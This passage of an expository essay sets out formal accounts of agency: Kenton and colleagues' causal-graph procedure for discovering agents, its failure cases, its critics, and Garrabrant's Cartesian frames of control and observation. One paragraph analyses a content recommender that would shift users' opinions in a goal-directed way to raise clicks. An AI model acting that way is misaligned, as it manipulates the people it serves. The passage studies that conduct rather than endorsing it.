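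1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W no longer affects anything further on.
2. V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism when V no longer affects anything further on.

The experimenter stops one variable from affecting another by changing the second variable's mechanism so that it ignores the first. The experimenter has to change a mechanism because an agent must have the chance to take the change into account.

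The arrow from m(U) to m(D) passes both tests. The first test removes any further effects of getting the cheese. This model has none, so the mouse still responds to where the cheese tends to be. In the second test, the experimenter stops the mouse's choice from influencing where it ends up, so the mouse has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves.

The arrow from m(X) to m(D) fails the first test because the mouse cares about its position only as a way of getting the cheese. If it is equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ends up, it no longer has a reason to care about the ice.

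The procedure then labels a variable as a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal edge leads out of it. The mouse's choice is a decision, the cheese is the mouse's utility, and the mouse's position is neither. The procedure assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. It finds no agents in a system with no edges between mechanisms, such as a chain in which X affects Y and Y affects Z.

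The second test matters when something adapts without having a purpose. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends whatever content maximises predicted clicks. An earlier analysis judged this system safe if it predicted clicks from a model of the user's original opinions, because it would then gain nothing by changing those opinions. But if developers built the click predictor from past user data, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictor. The predictor adapts, but the predicted clicks affect nothing downstream in the model. The predictor would therefore still respond to how people react if the effects of predicted clicks were removed. This means the arrow representing that response isn't a terminal edge, so the procedure doesn't label the predicted clicks as a decision.

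However, the recommender adapts to the predictor, and through the predictor to how its own recommendations shift people's opinions. On this reading, it influences opinions in a goal-directed way. The original graph is the same whether or not developers trained the predictor on past data, so the modeller can't see the difference until they draw in the mechanisms.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give another reason for requiring adaptation. They call a mechanism an agent if it responds rationally to some utility function. Every mechanism meets this definition, because any response is rational if the function gives every outcome the same value. To exclude agents that qualify only in this way, they call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This rules out Dennett's lectern,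 which stays put whatever the consequences.

### Five assumptions and a theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. In plain words, these are:

1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility, and its decisions affect its utilities. If the modeller links each decision to the utilities it serves, each connected cluster is exactly one agent.
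2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent makes the best choice in every situation it could face, given how the others choose.
3. When two decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges leading into them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, and the agents can take the change into account.

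The second assumption uses subgame perfect equilibrium, a game theory concept that requires agents to choose well even in situations that never arise. If a real system meets all five assumptions, the procedure recovers its game graph exactly (Theorem 1). A game graph shows which variables affect which others, which are decisions or utilities, and which agent each decision or utility belongs to.

The proof shows why the assumptions are so strong. Suppose D is a decision that affects the utility U. The fifth assumption lets the experimenter make each variable on the path from D to U copy the one before it. U is then 1 if the agent chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0, so the agent chooses 1. When the experimenter reverses the last step, the agent switches to 0, which reveals the arrow from U's mechanism to the decision rule. If the experimenter cuts D off from everything it affects, all decision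 rules are equally good, and the agent keeps the same rule because of the third assumption. The arrow is therefore a terminal edge.

The correctness theorem therefore guarantees less than its name might suggest. It shows that the procedure will find the agents in a system where they optimise perfectly. It can't show that everything that adapts is an agent, because the fourth assumption rules out anything else that would pass both tests. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that without the full set of assumptions the procedure may label things as decisions that aren't. In a later abstract, they write that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

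Part of the guarantee holds under weaker conditions. According to Kenton and colleagues, the procedure still finds a decision if the model includes the agent's utility, or a variable through which the decision affects that utility. The included variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and the experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to.

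A real mouse that usually goes the better way would probably meet these conditions, because its habits would shift noticeably when the cheese moved. Its mistakes could still mislead the experimenter about what it wants. If the mouse kept reacting to the ice after its own position had stopped mattering, perhaps because it was slow to notice, the procedure could label that position as something the mouse valued for its own sake.

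### Thermostats and frozen policies

An installed thermostat fails the test, while the thermostat together with its designers passes. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that, in reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the frozen policy generally is not. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a policy so that it earns more reward. When training ends, the developers freeze the policy, which then keeps applying the same rule. A policy trained where the cheese is usually on the right will still go right after somebody moves the cheese to the left. If the developers trained it again in the new conditions, they would get a policy that goes left.

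Kenton and colleagues admit that considering how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. In practice, someone who wants to predict how next year's thermostat will behave in a building with a new kind of heater should ask what the designers are trying to achieve, because they can't tell from the present thermostat.

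The same reasoning extends to biology. In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' summary of the work, co-author Tom Everitt explains that a spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He compares it to the thermostat, which inherits its agency from its designers. He wants to reserve "proper agents" for systems that are agentic in themselves. A human would qualify because humans can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite. Everitt describes these thoughts as half-developed.

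In a critique of Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov objects that most people think of agents as physical systems, and that it is strange to call a system combined with the process of its creation an agent. This objection is about the word, and a defender could answer it by choosing another, such as Leventov's own suggestion, "consequentialist".

A more serious problem is that almost any useful object passes the test once the system includes its makers. The designer of a hammer would have given it another shape if nails worked differently. A hammer, a thermostat and a frozen go-playing network all fail alone and pass when their makers are included. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish between them, though anyone who has to predict their behaviour, or play against the network, needs to treat them very differently.

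MacDermott and colleagues offer a partial remedy by treating adaptation as a matter of degree. Someone who feels cold can dress more warmly at once, whereas a species may need many generations to evolve thicker fur. An experimenter could measure how fast a system adapts by making changes that last for different lengths of time, and how well it adapts by comparing its performance with and without the change. A thermostat adapts only as fast as its manufacturer brings out new models. Including the time that adaptation takes makes the verdict more informative, but it doesn't separate the hammer from the go network, since neither adapts faster than its makers do.

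The hammer and the network respond differently to what is in front of them, but the definition counts a response to an input as part of a fixed rule. Take a robot mouse with a frozen program that sends it to whichever side it sees the cheese on. If the experimenter moves the cheese, the robot follows, but its rule is the same as before, so it hasn't adapted. If the ice gets so slippery that the robot usually slides the wrong way, it keeps aiming at the cheese and missing. A living mouse could learn to aim at the empty side, and the definition captures this real difference between the two.

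If the robot also had a sensor for the ice and a line of code that made it aim the other way when the ice was very slippery, it would do what the living mouse does, still without changing its rule. Whether this counts as adaptation depends on whether the modeller treats the slipperiness of the ice as something the robot observes or as a mechanism to which its policy responds.

### Two systems that the procedure mislabels

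Kenton and colleagues report two cases in which their procedure gives the wrong answer. In both, the system breaks the first assumption, that each connected cluster of decisions and utilities is exactly one agent.

One case is an assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences. The human knows these preferences, but the robot sees only the human's choices and has to infer the preferences from them. Each makes two decisions, and they share a single utility. A terminal edge runs from that utility's mechanism to each of the four decision rules. Because the procedure groups everything that terminal edges connect, it assigns all four decisions to one agent.

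Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is right and the mistake comes from the rule for grouping decisions. They suggest that a condition about memory might correct it, but leave the details to future work. A single agent would normally remember at its second decision what it knew at its first, whereas a combined human-robot agent would know the preferences whenever the human acted and forget them whenever the robot did. The error is limited, because the procedure still finds the right decisions and the right utility and gets only the number of agents wrong. Some might accept that a human and a robot with exactly the same goal form one agent.

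The other case is more damaging, because the procedure fails to find an agent at all. Two agents affect each other's utility, but the first agent's action doesn't affect its own. Suppose a householder decides each night whether to switch on a silent alarm. The alarm doesn't stop a burglar from taking anything, but it leads to his arrest later. The burglar can't see whether it is on. The householder cares only about whether there is a break-in, and the burglar cares about the loot and the arrest. Switching on the alarm tonight doesn't prevent a break-in tonight. But if burglars know that this householder usually switches it on, they will stay away, so the householder has a good reason for the habit.

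The procedure misses this reason. It tests for an arrow from the householder's utility to the householder's decision rule while holding all other mechanisms fixed, including the burglar's rule. With the burglar's rule fixed, the householder's habits make no difference to break-ins, so the householder has no reason to adapt. The procedure therefore finds no terminal edge and labels both the alarm and the householder's utility as chance variables.

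Deterrence, promises and reputation all work this way, by influencing what other people expect. Kenton and colleagues recognise that the first agent's decision rule can affect its utility through the other agent's rule, but their second and third assumptions rule out agents that exploit this. They leave open which agents would learn to do so and how to extend the procedure to cover them.

### What it takes to be aware of a change

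Kenton and colleagues repeatedly make adaptation conditional on awareness. In their examples, the firm adapts if somebody makes it aware of the change in its customers, and the mouse adapts if it is aware that the cheese has moved. An experimenter can meet this condition for a person by telling them about the change, but a mouse has to learn of it from experience. If the mouse keeps going right after the experimenter has moved the cheese, it will find the cheese in about three runs out of ten instead of seven. After ten runs with three successes, the mouse has good evidence that something has changed, because that result is about 30 times as probable under the new conditions as under the old ones. After one or two runs, it has much less evidence. The experimenter therefore has to decide how long to wait, and Kenton and colleagues note that a perfectly precise measurement would take infinitely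 many runs.

A system that doesn't respond may therefore be unable to adapt, or it may not have detected the change. An engineer can easily settle this for a thermostat by inspecting it and seeing that no information about the heater can affect its switching rule. This is much harder for an animal or a network that nobody fully understands. A clear response is good evidence that a system is an agent, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it isn't.

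When there are several agents, the experimenter also has to say which of them know about the intervention. Faster police responses to alarms will deter only those burglars who have heard about them. According to *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024), earlier work assumed that either all the agents could see an intervention before choosing their policies or none of them could. The paper extends the theory so that an agent can see any subset of the interventions before choosing its policy.

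Ryan Carey, in a comment on the summary of the work, argues that an action's effects come after it, so only something that represents them beforehand can influence the choice of that action. A modeller therefore needs to know what counts as a policy and a representation. Carey asks whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate its belief about the coming battle would have to be. He doubts that such questions have objectively right answers. He thinks the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

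Everitt agrees that the formalism relies on a division between object-level and mechanism variables, but points out that repeated runs provide a natural one. Whatever happens within a run is object-level, and whatever stays fixed until the next run is a mechanism. This works for an animal that learns slowly. Leventov objects that people who reflect on what they are doing can change their policy in response to a single event. Other people who know this will take it into account, so object-level events can change the mechanisms within a single run.

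Everitt also says that the main value of the work is conceptual. He concedes that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in a room, but says it helps to know what experiment would in principle settle the question. Leventov finds this hard to reconcile with the paper's talk of discovering agents from empirical data. In his view, a mechanism that nobody can intervene on, and that can be observed only through the variable it governs, is a product of the modeller's imagination.

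The force of his objection depends on the system. In a simulated gridworld, an experimenter can set the ice and the cheese at will, and so can carry out the test that the definition provides. But nobody can change how a firm's customers respond to prices in all the ways the fifth assumption requires. A modeller applying the definition to the firm has to predict how the firm would respond to such changes, probably by assuming that it wants to make a profit.

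## Agency as a division of the world: Cartesian frames

A modeller who uses a Cartesian frame assumes an agent from the start, then works out what that agent could bring about and what it could take into account when choosing. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the theory in a series of posts beginning with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020). Garrabrant and colleagues present only part of it in their 2021 paper, and the definitions of control and observation used here come from the posts.

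*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the problem that the theory grew out of. Traditional models of rational action treat an agent as separate from its environment and able to act on it from outside. Garrabrant gives the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which is as sharply separated from its environment as the soul is from matter in Descartes's philosophy. Real agents, however, are physical parts of the world they act on, so they also have to reason about themselves. A Cartesian frame keeps the separation between agent and environment but treats it as one of many ways to divide the same world. In a football match, the modeller can take a whole team as the agent and put the opponents in its environment, or take a single player as the agent and put her team-mates in the environment too.

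### Options, states and worlds

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that gives a world a · e for each option a and state e. If the sets are finite, the modeller can write the frame as a decision matrix, with options as rows and states as columns. An option may be a single action or a complete plan, such as a chess player's reply to every position she might meet. The frame contains no information about what the agent wants, how likely each state is, or which option the agent will take.

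Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway. The highway always gets her there on time. The seaside road has a good view in the sun and none under cloud, and in the rain it also makes her late. The worlds in this frame are numbers for how much she likes each outcome.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

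Suppose the modeller adds a third option, taking the highway with the radio on, and the driver doesn't care about the radio. The new row is 5, 5, 5, the same as the highway row. Garrabrant and colleagues count two options as the same act if they lead to the same world in every state. Similarly, a foggy day that makes her late on the seaside road but not on the highway would repeat the rain column.

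Deleting all such duplicates gives the biextensional collapse of the frame. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapsed matrices are the same apart from the names of the rows and columns. A modeller therefore can't make an agent more powerful by listing the same option under several names. But whether two options are duplicates depends on how much detail the worlds include. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, a later post in the series, covers changes in that detail.

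Now suppose the driver discovers a country road that is as fast as the highway and has a nice view in any weather. Her matrix gains a row:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

To compare the two frames, Garrabrant and colleagues use a morphism, which is a pair of functions. One function, g, translates each option in the first frame into an option in the second. The other, h, works in the opposite direction and translates each state in the second frame into a state in the first. They must satisfy

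a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every option a in the first frame and every state f in the second, where ⋆ is the second frame's function. In other words, the old option must give the same result in the translated state as the translated option gives in the new state. For the driver, g sends each old road to itself and h sends each kind of weather to itself. The seaside road in the rain gives 1 in both matrices, and the other entries agree in the same way. No morphism goes from the larger frame to the smaller one, because the country road always gives 6 and the smaller matrix has no 6 in it.

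Garrabrant takes a morphism from one frame to another to mean that the second agent is at least as strong as the first. If an option a in the first frame always leads to a world with some property, so does g(a) in the second, because every result of g(a) is also a result of a. An agent can also become stronger in this sense without gaining options. If the modeller deletes the rain column, there is a morphism from the old frame to the new one, since each remaining state translates to itself. Strength doesn't depend on the agent's preferences, so the driver would still be at least as strong if she hated the country road.

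### What the agent controls and observes

The main example in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* is a person who sees whether it is raining before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The environment has two states, rain and sun. Each of her options is a plan for both kinds of weather, and each world specifies the weather and whether she has the umbrella.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
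| Never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

A set of worlds represents a fact. For instance, the two worlds in which she has an umbrella represent the fact that she has one. Garrabrant defines four things that an agent may be able to do with a set S of worlds:

- The agent can ensure S if some option leads to a world in S whatever the state, so that one row of the matrix lies entirely inside S.
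- The agent can prevent S if some option leads to a world outside S whatever the state, so that one row lies entirely outside S.
- The agent controls S if it can both ensure and prevent S.
- The agent can observe S if, for any two options a and b, it also has an option c that copies a inside S and b outside S. More exactly, c · e equals a · e whenever c · e is in S, and equals b · e whenever c · e is not in S.

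The person controls whether she has an umbrella, because always carrying one ensures it and never carrying one prevents it. She doesn't control the rain, because every row contains one rainy world and one sunny world. She also controls whether her umbrella matches the weather, because she can choose to carry it only when it rains, which ensures a match, or only when it's sunny, which prevents one.

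Garrabrant's definition of control is strict. The person can prevent herself from being caught in the rain without an umbrella, but she can't ensure that she is caught, since it may be sunny. So she doesn't control whether she is caught, even though her choice affects it.

She can observe the rain because, for any two of her options, the table has one that follows the first in rain and the second in sun. For example, following "never carry" in rain and "always carry" in sun means carrying an umbrella only in sun, which is one of the options in the table. The same holds for every other pair, because the four options cover every combination of a choice for rain and a choice for sun. If she had to decide before seeing the weather, she would have only "always carry" and "never carry". She would still control the umbrella, but she couldn't observe the rain, because the table would lack the plans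 that combine them.

The matrix doesn't mark any of her four options as more basic than the others. We could treat carrying and not carrying the umbrella as her basic actions and build the other two options from them as more complicated policies. Garrabrant points out that we could equally start from carrying it exactly when it rains and carrying it exactly when it is sunny, and then always carrying it becomes the complicated policy. Because control applies to facts about the world, the modeller also needn't decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she utters.

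A less attractive consequence of the definition of observation is that adding options can reduce what an agent observes, though it never reduces what the agent controls. Suppose the person's only options are to carry an umbrella always or only in rain. By the definition she can observe the rain, because following one option in rain and the other in sun always amounts to one of the two options she already has. If she gains the option of never carrying an umbrella, she can no longer observe the rain, because she lacks the option of carrying it only in sun. Adding that fourth option restores the observation.

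With the first three options, she can already carry an umbrella when it rains and leave it at home otherwise. Garrabrant's definition counts her as observing the rain only if she can respond to it in every way her options allow, which is more than most people would require. Observation therefore depends on her whole set of options, so a modeller who leaves out a silly plan may change whether she counts as observing the rain.

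Under Garrabrant's definition, an agent can also observe whatever follows logically from what it observes. If someone can observe whether it is raining and whether it is Sunday, she can also observe whether it is a rainy Sunday. The definition doesn't distinguish sensory data from the conclusions an agent draws from them, whereas conventional models of agents usually separate the two.

### Why control excludes observation

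In Garrabrant's sense, the person can't observe whether she has an umbrella. She would need an option that acts as "never carry" if she has one and as "always carry" if she doesn't. No such option can exist, because it would leave her without an umbrella if she had one and give her one if she didn't.

Garrabrant proves in the same way that no agent can both control and observe the same set of worlds. Suppose an agent could do both for some set S, and take any state e of the environment.

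1. Since the agent can prevent S, it has an option a for which a · e is outside S.
2. Since the agent can ensure S, it has an option b for which b · e is inside S.
3. Since the agent can observe S, it has an option c that copies a inside S and b outside S.
4. If c · e is inside S, it equals a · e, which is outside S. If c · e is outside S, it equals b · e, which is inside S. Both are contradictions.

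The proof requires at least one state e. A degenerate frame with options but no states has an empty matrix and describes no outcomes. In such a frame, every requirement of the form "whatever the state" holds trivially, so the agent both controls and observes every set.

The environment alone must settle anything an agent can observe, because a column containing worlds both inside and outside S would again produce a contradiction by steps 3 and 4. But a fact that the environment settles may still be unobservable, as the rain is for the person who has to decide before seeing the weather.

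The agent can't observe an umbrella she is holding because her options are complete plans, and a plan can't depend on its own result. Her later decisions can still depend on earlier ones. A modeller can represent this with Garrabrant and colleagues' externalising operation, which moves part of the agent's choice into the environment.

Suppose a diner chooses an Italian or an Indian restaurant and then one of two dishes there. If the modeller treats her as one agent, she controls which restaurant she eats in. If the modeller instead externalises that choice, the remaining agent only chooses dishes. Its four options are plans that name one dish for each restaurant. The new matrix has the same form as the umbrella table, with restaurants in place of weather, so this agent can observe the restaurant but not control it. Garrabrant sees a hint of time in this, since the facts an agent observes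 must in some sense come before the facts it controls.

Adding an unlikely state to the model can remove all of an agent's control. Garrabrant adds to the umbrella example a state in which a meteor hits the Earth before the person is born. The meteor world is now possible whichever option she takes, so she can no longer ensure that she has an umbrella, only that she has one if there is no meteor. She now controls nothing. By the definition, she can even observe the meteor, because all her options have the same result when it strikes. If the modeller assumes there will be no meteor and deletes its column, she controls the umbrella again.

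The mouse on the icy floor raises the same difficulty. Suppose the states are slipping and keeping its footing, and the worlds specify only where it ends up. Whichever way the mouse chooses to go, it may end up on either side, so it doesn't control its position. Yet its choice puts it on the side it wants three times out of four, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels that choice a decision. A frame can't express these odds, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities to future work.

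### Subagents and commitment

Modellers often want to compare different agents in the same set of worlds. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues note that a modeller can treat a corporation as a single agent or as a collection of departments and employees. They call the sales department a subagent of the corporation. An assistant may be a subagent of both the sales department and the corporation without being a subagent of the finance department.

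Their definition treats a team member as playing a game whose outcome is what the team does. Suppose a member takes option b while her team-mates do f, and the team as a result takes option b ⋆ f. If the team's environment is in state e, the resulting world is

(b ⋆ f) · e.

The member's environment consists of both f and e, since she chooses neither what her team-mates do nor what happens outside the team. One frame's agent is a subagent of another's if a modeller can build the first frame from the second in this way, ignoring duplicate rows and columns.

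For example, two people can move a piano only if both of them lift. Together they control whether it moves. Either one can prevent it from moving by refusing to lift, but can't ensure that it moves, since the other may refuse. Each is a subagent of the pair and controls less than the pair does.

The definition also covers commitment. If the driver promises never to take the country road, she is left with the seaside road and the highway. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the driver after the promise as a subagent of the driver before it. She has no team-mates, so she differs only in having fewer options. They call such an agent an additive subagent, because adding the missing options restores the original agent. A member of the piano-moving pair is a multiplicative subagent, because the members' choices combine to make each of the pair's options. Garrabrant's *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*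 describes additive subagents as having fewer options and multiplicative subagents as having less refined ones.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the modeller can produce every subagent of an agent in two steps. The first restricts the agent's options, as in a commitment, and the second treats part of the restricted agent as environment. Either step may leave the agent unchanged.

A commitment can't increase what an agent controls, but it may remove more control than one would expect. If one person has promised to go to the Odeon and another has promised to go to the Ritz, neither controls which film she sees, but someone free to choose between the cinemas does. In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Garrabrant (2020) originally claimed that an agent free to choose between two other agents' options controls exactly what at least one of them controls. He withdrew the claim after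 Ramana Kumar posted a counterexample in the comments.

Two agents can also be subagents of each other without being equivalent. Suppose a chair can approve a plan, reject it or leave the decision to her deputy, and the worlds record only whether the plan goes ahead. The chair is a subagent of the pair, since the deputy also helps decide what they do together. Now suppose she commits to not delegating. The deputy's decision no longer matters, so the deputy's columns become duplicates. Once the modeller deletes them, the chair's matrix has just two entries, approval and rejection, and so does the matrix for the pair. The pair is therefore equivalent to a committed version of the chair, which makes the pair a subagent of the chair. A modeller can't tell from the subagent relation alone which of them is the larger agent.

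### The assumption of free choice

The modeller gets these lists and comparisons instead of a yes-or-no verdict. They follow from the matrix, and a modeller can fill in a matrix for almost anything. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of the posts does so for the atmosphere. The atmosphere's "options" are to trap sunlight or not, and the ice sheets in its environment either melt or don't. The world is hot if the atmosphere traps sunlight and the ice melts, cool if neither happens, and neutral if only one does.

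By trapping sunlight, the atmosphere ensures that the world isn't cool. It controls nothing, because either of its options can lead to a neutral world. The newsletter's summary uses this example because nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent. The mathematics still allows one to do so. The atmosphere's lack of control doesn't disqualify it, since the person threatened by the meteor controls nothing either.

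The modeller can swap the rows and columns of the umbrella table, which makes the weather the agent and the person's plans its environment. The weather then controls whether it rains, just as the person controlled whether she carried an umbrella. Every frame can be swapped this way, and Garrabrant intends this symmetry. Something other than the frame must therefore distinguish a person, who makes choices, from the weather, which does not.

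One obvious objection is that the theory assumes what a test for agency should establish. Garrabrant and colleagues say openly that their most basic assumption is that an agent can choose freely among its available actions. A modeller could give the installed thermostat four options, which are to heat always, never, only when the room is cold, or only when it is warm. The matrix would then have the same form as the umbrella table, so the thermostat would control the heating and observe whether the room is cold. If the modeller listed only the rule that the thermostat actually follows, it would control nothing. An engineer could say which list is better after looking at the wiring, but the frame provides no way to decide.

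Garrabrant and colleagues reasonably defend this assumption on the grounds that decision theory has always made it. They quote the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who defined an act as a proposition that an agent has the power to make true if he pleases. Decision theorists usually take a set of acts as given and ask which is best, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues ask how such sets change when people join a team, make a promise or describe their situation differently. Someone choosing between two roads must treat both as open to her, or she would have nothing to decide. Garrabrant accordingly describes a frame as adding a first-person perspective to a set of possible worlds.

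This defence works for someone thinking about her own choice, but it doesn't help a modeller who wants to determine from outside whether a thermostat has such a perspective. So the objection succeeds against using frames to detect agents, but it doesn't refute the theory as Garrabrant proposed it.

Even when a person clearly makes choices, the modeller has to decide what would stay the same if that person chose differently. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, shows why this matters. A player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a clear one containing a smaller prize. A very reliable predictor has put a large sum in the opaque box only if it expected her to take that box alone. In the usual matrix, which Garrabrant and colleagues give as an example, there are two states: the opaque box is full, or it is empty. The player doesn't control which state holds, because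 each of her options is compatible with both.

But Garrabrant also allows a state to represent how the world depends on what the agent does. A modeller who trusts the predictor completely could use a single state, in which the box is full if the agent takes it alone and empty if she takes both. In this frame the agent controls whether the box is full. Both matrices are Cartesian frames, and the modeller has to choose between them before working out what the agent controls.

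The experiments of Kenton and colleagues could help the modeller build a frame. If a mouse changes direction when the cheese moves, the modeller has a good reason to list going left and going right as options. But the experiments show what the mouse does after it has had time to adapt. They don't show whether it could have gone left today, while the cheese was still on the right, and the modeller has to answer that question before writing down the first row.

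## Adding and splitting variables

Adding a variable to a model, or splitting one value into two, often changes the verdict of a test for agency without making it more accurate, even though the system itself stays the same. The extra detail can change which variable counts as a decision or make an agent disappear. In one example below, it changes the odds from 44 to 1 in favour of an agent to nearly 5 to 1 in favour of a device. What an agent controls in a Cartesian frame is more stable under such changes, but what it observes is not.

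### Three models of one thermometer

Kenton and colleagues give an example in which the variable identified as the decision changes. A designer draws a blueprint B for a thermometer, a factory builds a thermometer T from it, and C records whether the readings are correct, so the graph is B → T → C. Three modellers apply the procedure for finding decisions and utilities to this system, each with a different set of variables.

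| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

The modeller who includes all three variables finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if the factory read blueprints by another convention, or if people measured temperature on another scale. So the mechanisms m(T) and m(C) both have arrows to m(B), the designer's rule. Only the arrow from m(C) is terminal, because the designer would have no reason to care about the factory's convention if correctness no longer depended on which thermometer the factory built.

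The modeller who leaves out the blueprint finds that a change of scale leads to a different thermometer, and so draws an arrow from m(C) to m(T). The larger model has no such arrow, but the two models don't contradict each other, because m(T) means something different in each. Suppose a blueprint can specify Celsius or Fahrenheit, and the factory follows it 95 per cent of the time. In the larger model, m(T) is the factory's reliability in following blueprints, which stays at 95 per cent whatever scale people use. In the smaller model there is no blueprint for T to depend on, so m(T) is the proportion of the factory's thermometers that are in Celsius. If the designer wants correct readings, that proportion is 95 per cent in a country that uses Celsius and 5 per cent in one that uses Fahrenheit.

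If the modeller leaves out correctness, the designer appears to want a certain kind of thermometer for its own sake. In the model with all three variables, an experimenter can cut the link from the thermometer to the correctness of its readings, and the designer then stops responding to the factory's convention. The model without correctness doesn't include that link, so the experimenter can't cut it. The readings still depend on the thermometer in reality, so the designer still has a reason to respond, and the procedure labels the thermometer as the utility.

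Kenton and colleagues consider all three verdicts reasonable in context. They explain that, generally, if a model leaves out a utility but includes the variables that directly cause it, the procedure labels those variables as utilities. If the model leaves out a decision but includes the variables that the decision directly affects, the procedure labels those variables as decisions. They conclude that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the choice of variables.

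All three models contain one agent with an interest in thermometers, but their utility labels support different predictions. If the country switched to Fahrenheit, someone who thinks the designer wants Celsius thermometers would expect more of them, while someone who thinks the designer wants correct readings would expect a new blueprint. A utility label is therefore reliable for prediction only while whatever lies beyond the labelled variable stays the same.

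### Including what a learner has seen

A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly between options, called arms, whose rewards are unknown. Kenton and colleagues use one to show how a modeller can turn a history of separate rounds into a model with a single decision. They start with two rounds. In each, the algorithm picks an arm X and receives a reward U. Its policy in round two depends on the arm and reward from round one.

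The modeller first marginalises out the arm and the reward of round one. The odds of a reward previously affected the later policy through the reward that the algorithm received in that round, and now they affect it directly. The modeller then merges each mechanism across the two rounds, so that m(U) covers the odds and m(X) covers the policy. Intervening on a merged mechanism means setting it in both rounds, while observing it means looking at round two. The resulting model has a terminal edge from m(U) to m(X), so the procedure labels the arm as a decision and the reward as a utility.

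Kenton and colleagues don't discuss what happens if a modeller carries out these steps in reverse, but their definitions settle it. Suppose there are two arms. Arm A pays four times in five, and arm B pays once in five. The algorithm tosses a coin to choose its first arm. It then picks the same arm again if it paid and switches if it didn't. It picks A in round two if it tried A and won or tried B and lost, which has probability

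0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8.

If the experimenter swaps the odds of the two arms before round one, this probability falls to 0.2. The policy responds to the odds, so a modeller who leaves out the events of round one draws an arrow from the odds to the policy.

Now suppose the modeller includes the first arm and the first reward as variables. Under leave-one-out discovery, the experimenter must hold both constant while changing the odds. If the first arm was A and it gave a reward, the algorithm picks A again whether A's chance of a reward is four in five or one in five. The algorithm could learn about the odds only from the first reward, which the experimenter has fixed, so the arrow from the odds to the policy disappears.

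The larger model instead has a new arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism, because changing the first reward changes the later policy. A mechanised model allows arrows only between object-level variables, between mechanisms, and from each mechanism to the variable it governs. Before looking for terminal edges, the algorithm checks for arrows like this one and returns an error if it finds any. It therefore gives no verdict on the larger model, although it gave a clear one before the two variables were added.

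The modeller can avoid the error by treating the choice in round two as an ordinary response to the events of round one. The mechanism for that choice is then the learning rule, "repeat a rewarded choice, otherwise switch", and no arrow runs the wrong way. But the algorithm follows this rule whatever the odds are, so there are no arrows between mechanisms and the procedure finds no agent. Depending on how the modeller describes the first round, the procedure can classify the same bandit algorithm as an agent, classify it as a non-agent, or produce an error.

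Kenton and colleagues could reasonably reply that the experimenter should measure the policy only after learning has settled. On this view, the early rounds are part of how the policy forms, so the modeller shouldn't list them alongside the round under study. The error is even useful, because a modeller can learn from it that they have mixed up the two time scales. But the modeller then has to leave out real events that they could easily measure and choose a time scale before the test begins.

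As the bandit example shows, whether an arrow is direct depends on which variables the model includes, because a direct arrow means only that nothing else in the model lies between its two variables. If a modeller leaves out the switch between a thermostat's reading and the room, the arrow from the reading to the room is direct. In ordinary causal modelling this dependence does little harm, because a modeller who includes the switch can still follow the path from the reading to the room. It matters more in this procedure, which labels a variable as a decision only if a terminal edge leads directly into its mechanism. Anything an agent learns from lies between the world and its policy, so a modeller could also remove the direct arrow by including the past runs of the mouse on the ice, or the sales figures that a firm uses to set its price.

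An obvious repair is to look for paths instead of direct arrows. Kenton and colleagues do this informally for the content recommender. They treat a path through the click predictor as a sign that the recommender responds to its effect on users' opinions. A general rule would need new versions of the two tests for terminal edges and a new proof, since their theorem covers only the versions that use direct arrows.

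### Too few interventions

The modeller also decides which settings of each mechanism to try, and a poor choice can hide an agent. For instance, the mouse on the ice keeps going right if the chance that the cheese is on the right falls only from 0.9 to 0.6.

One might hope to solve this by trying more values. Let q be the chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse still slips a quarter of the time, going right succeeds with probability

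0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q.

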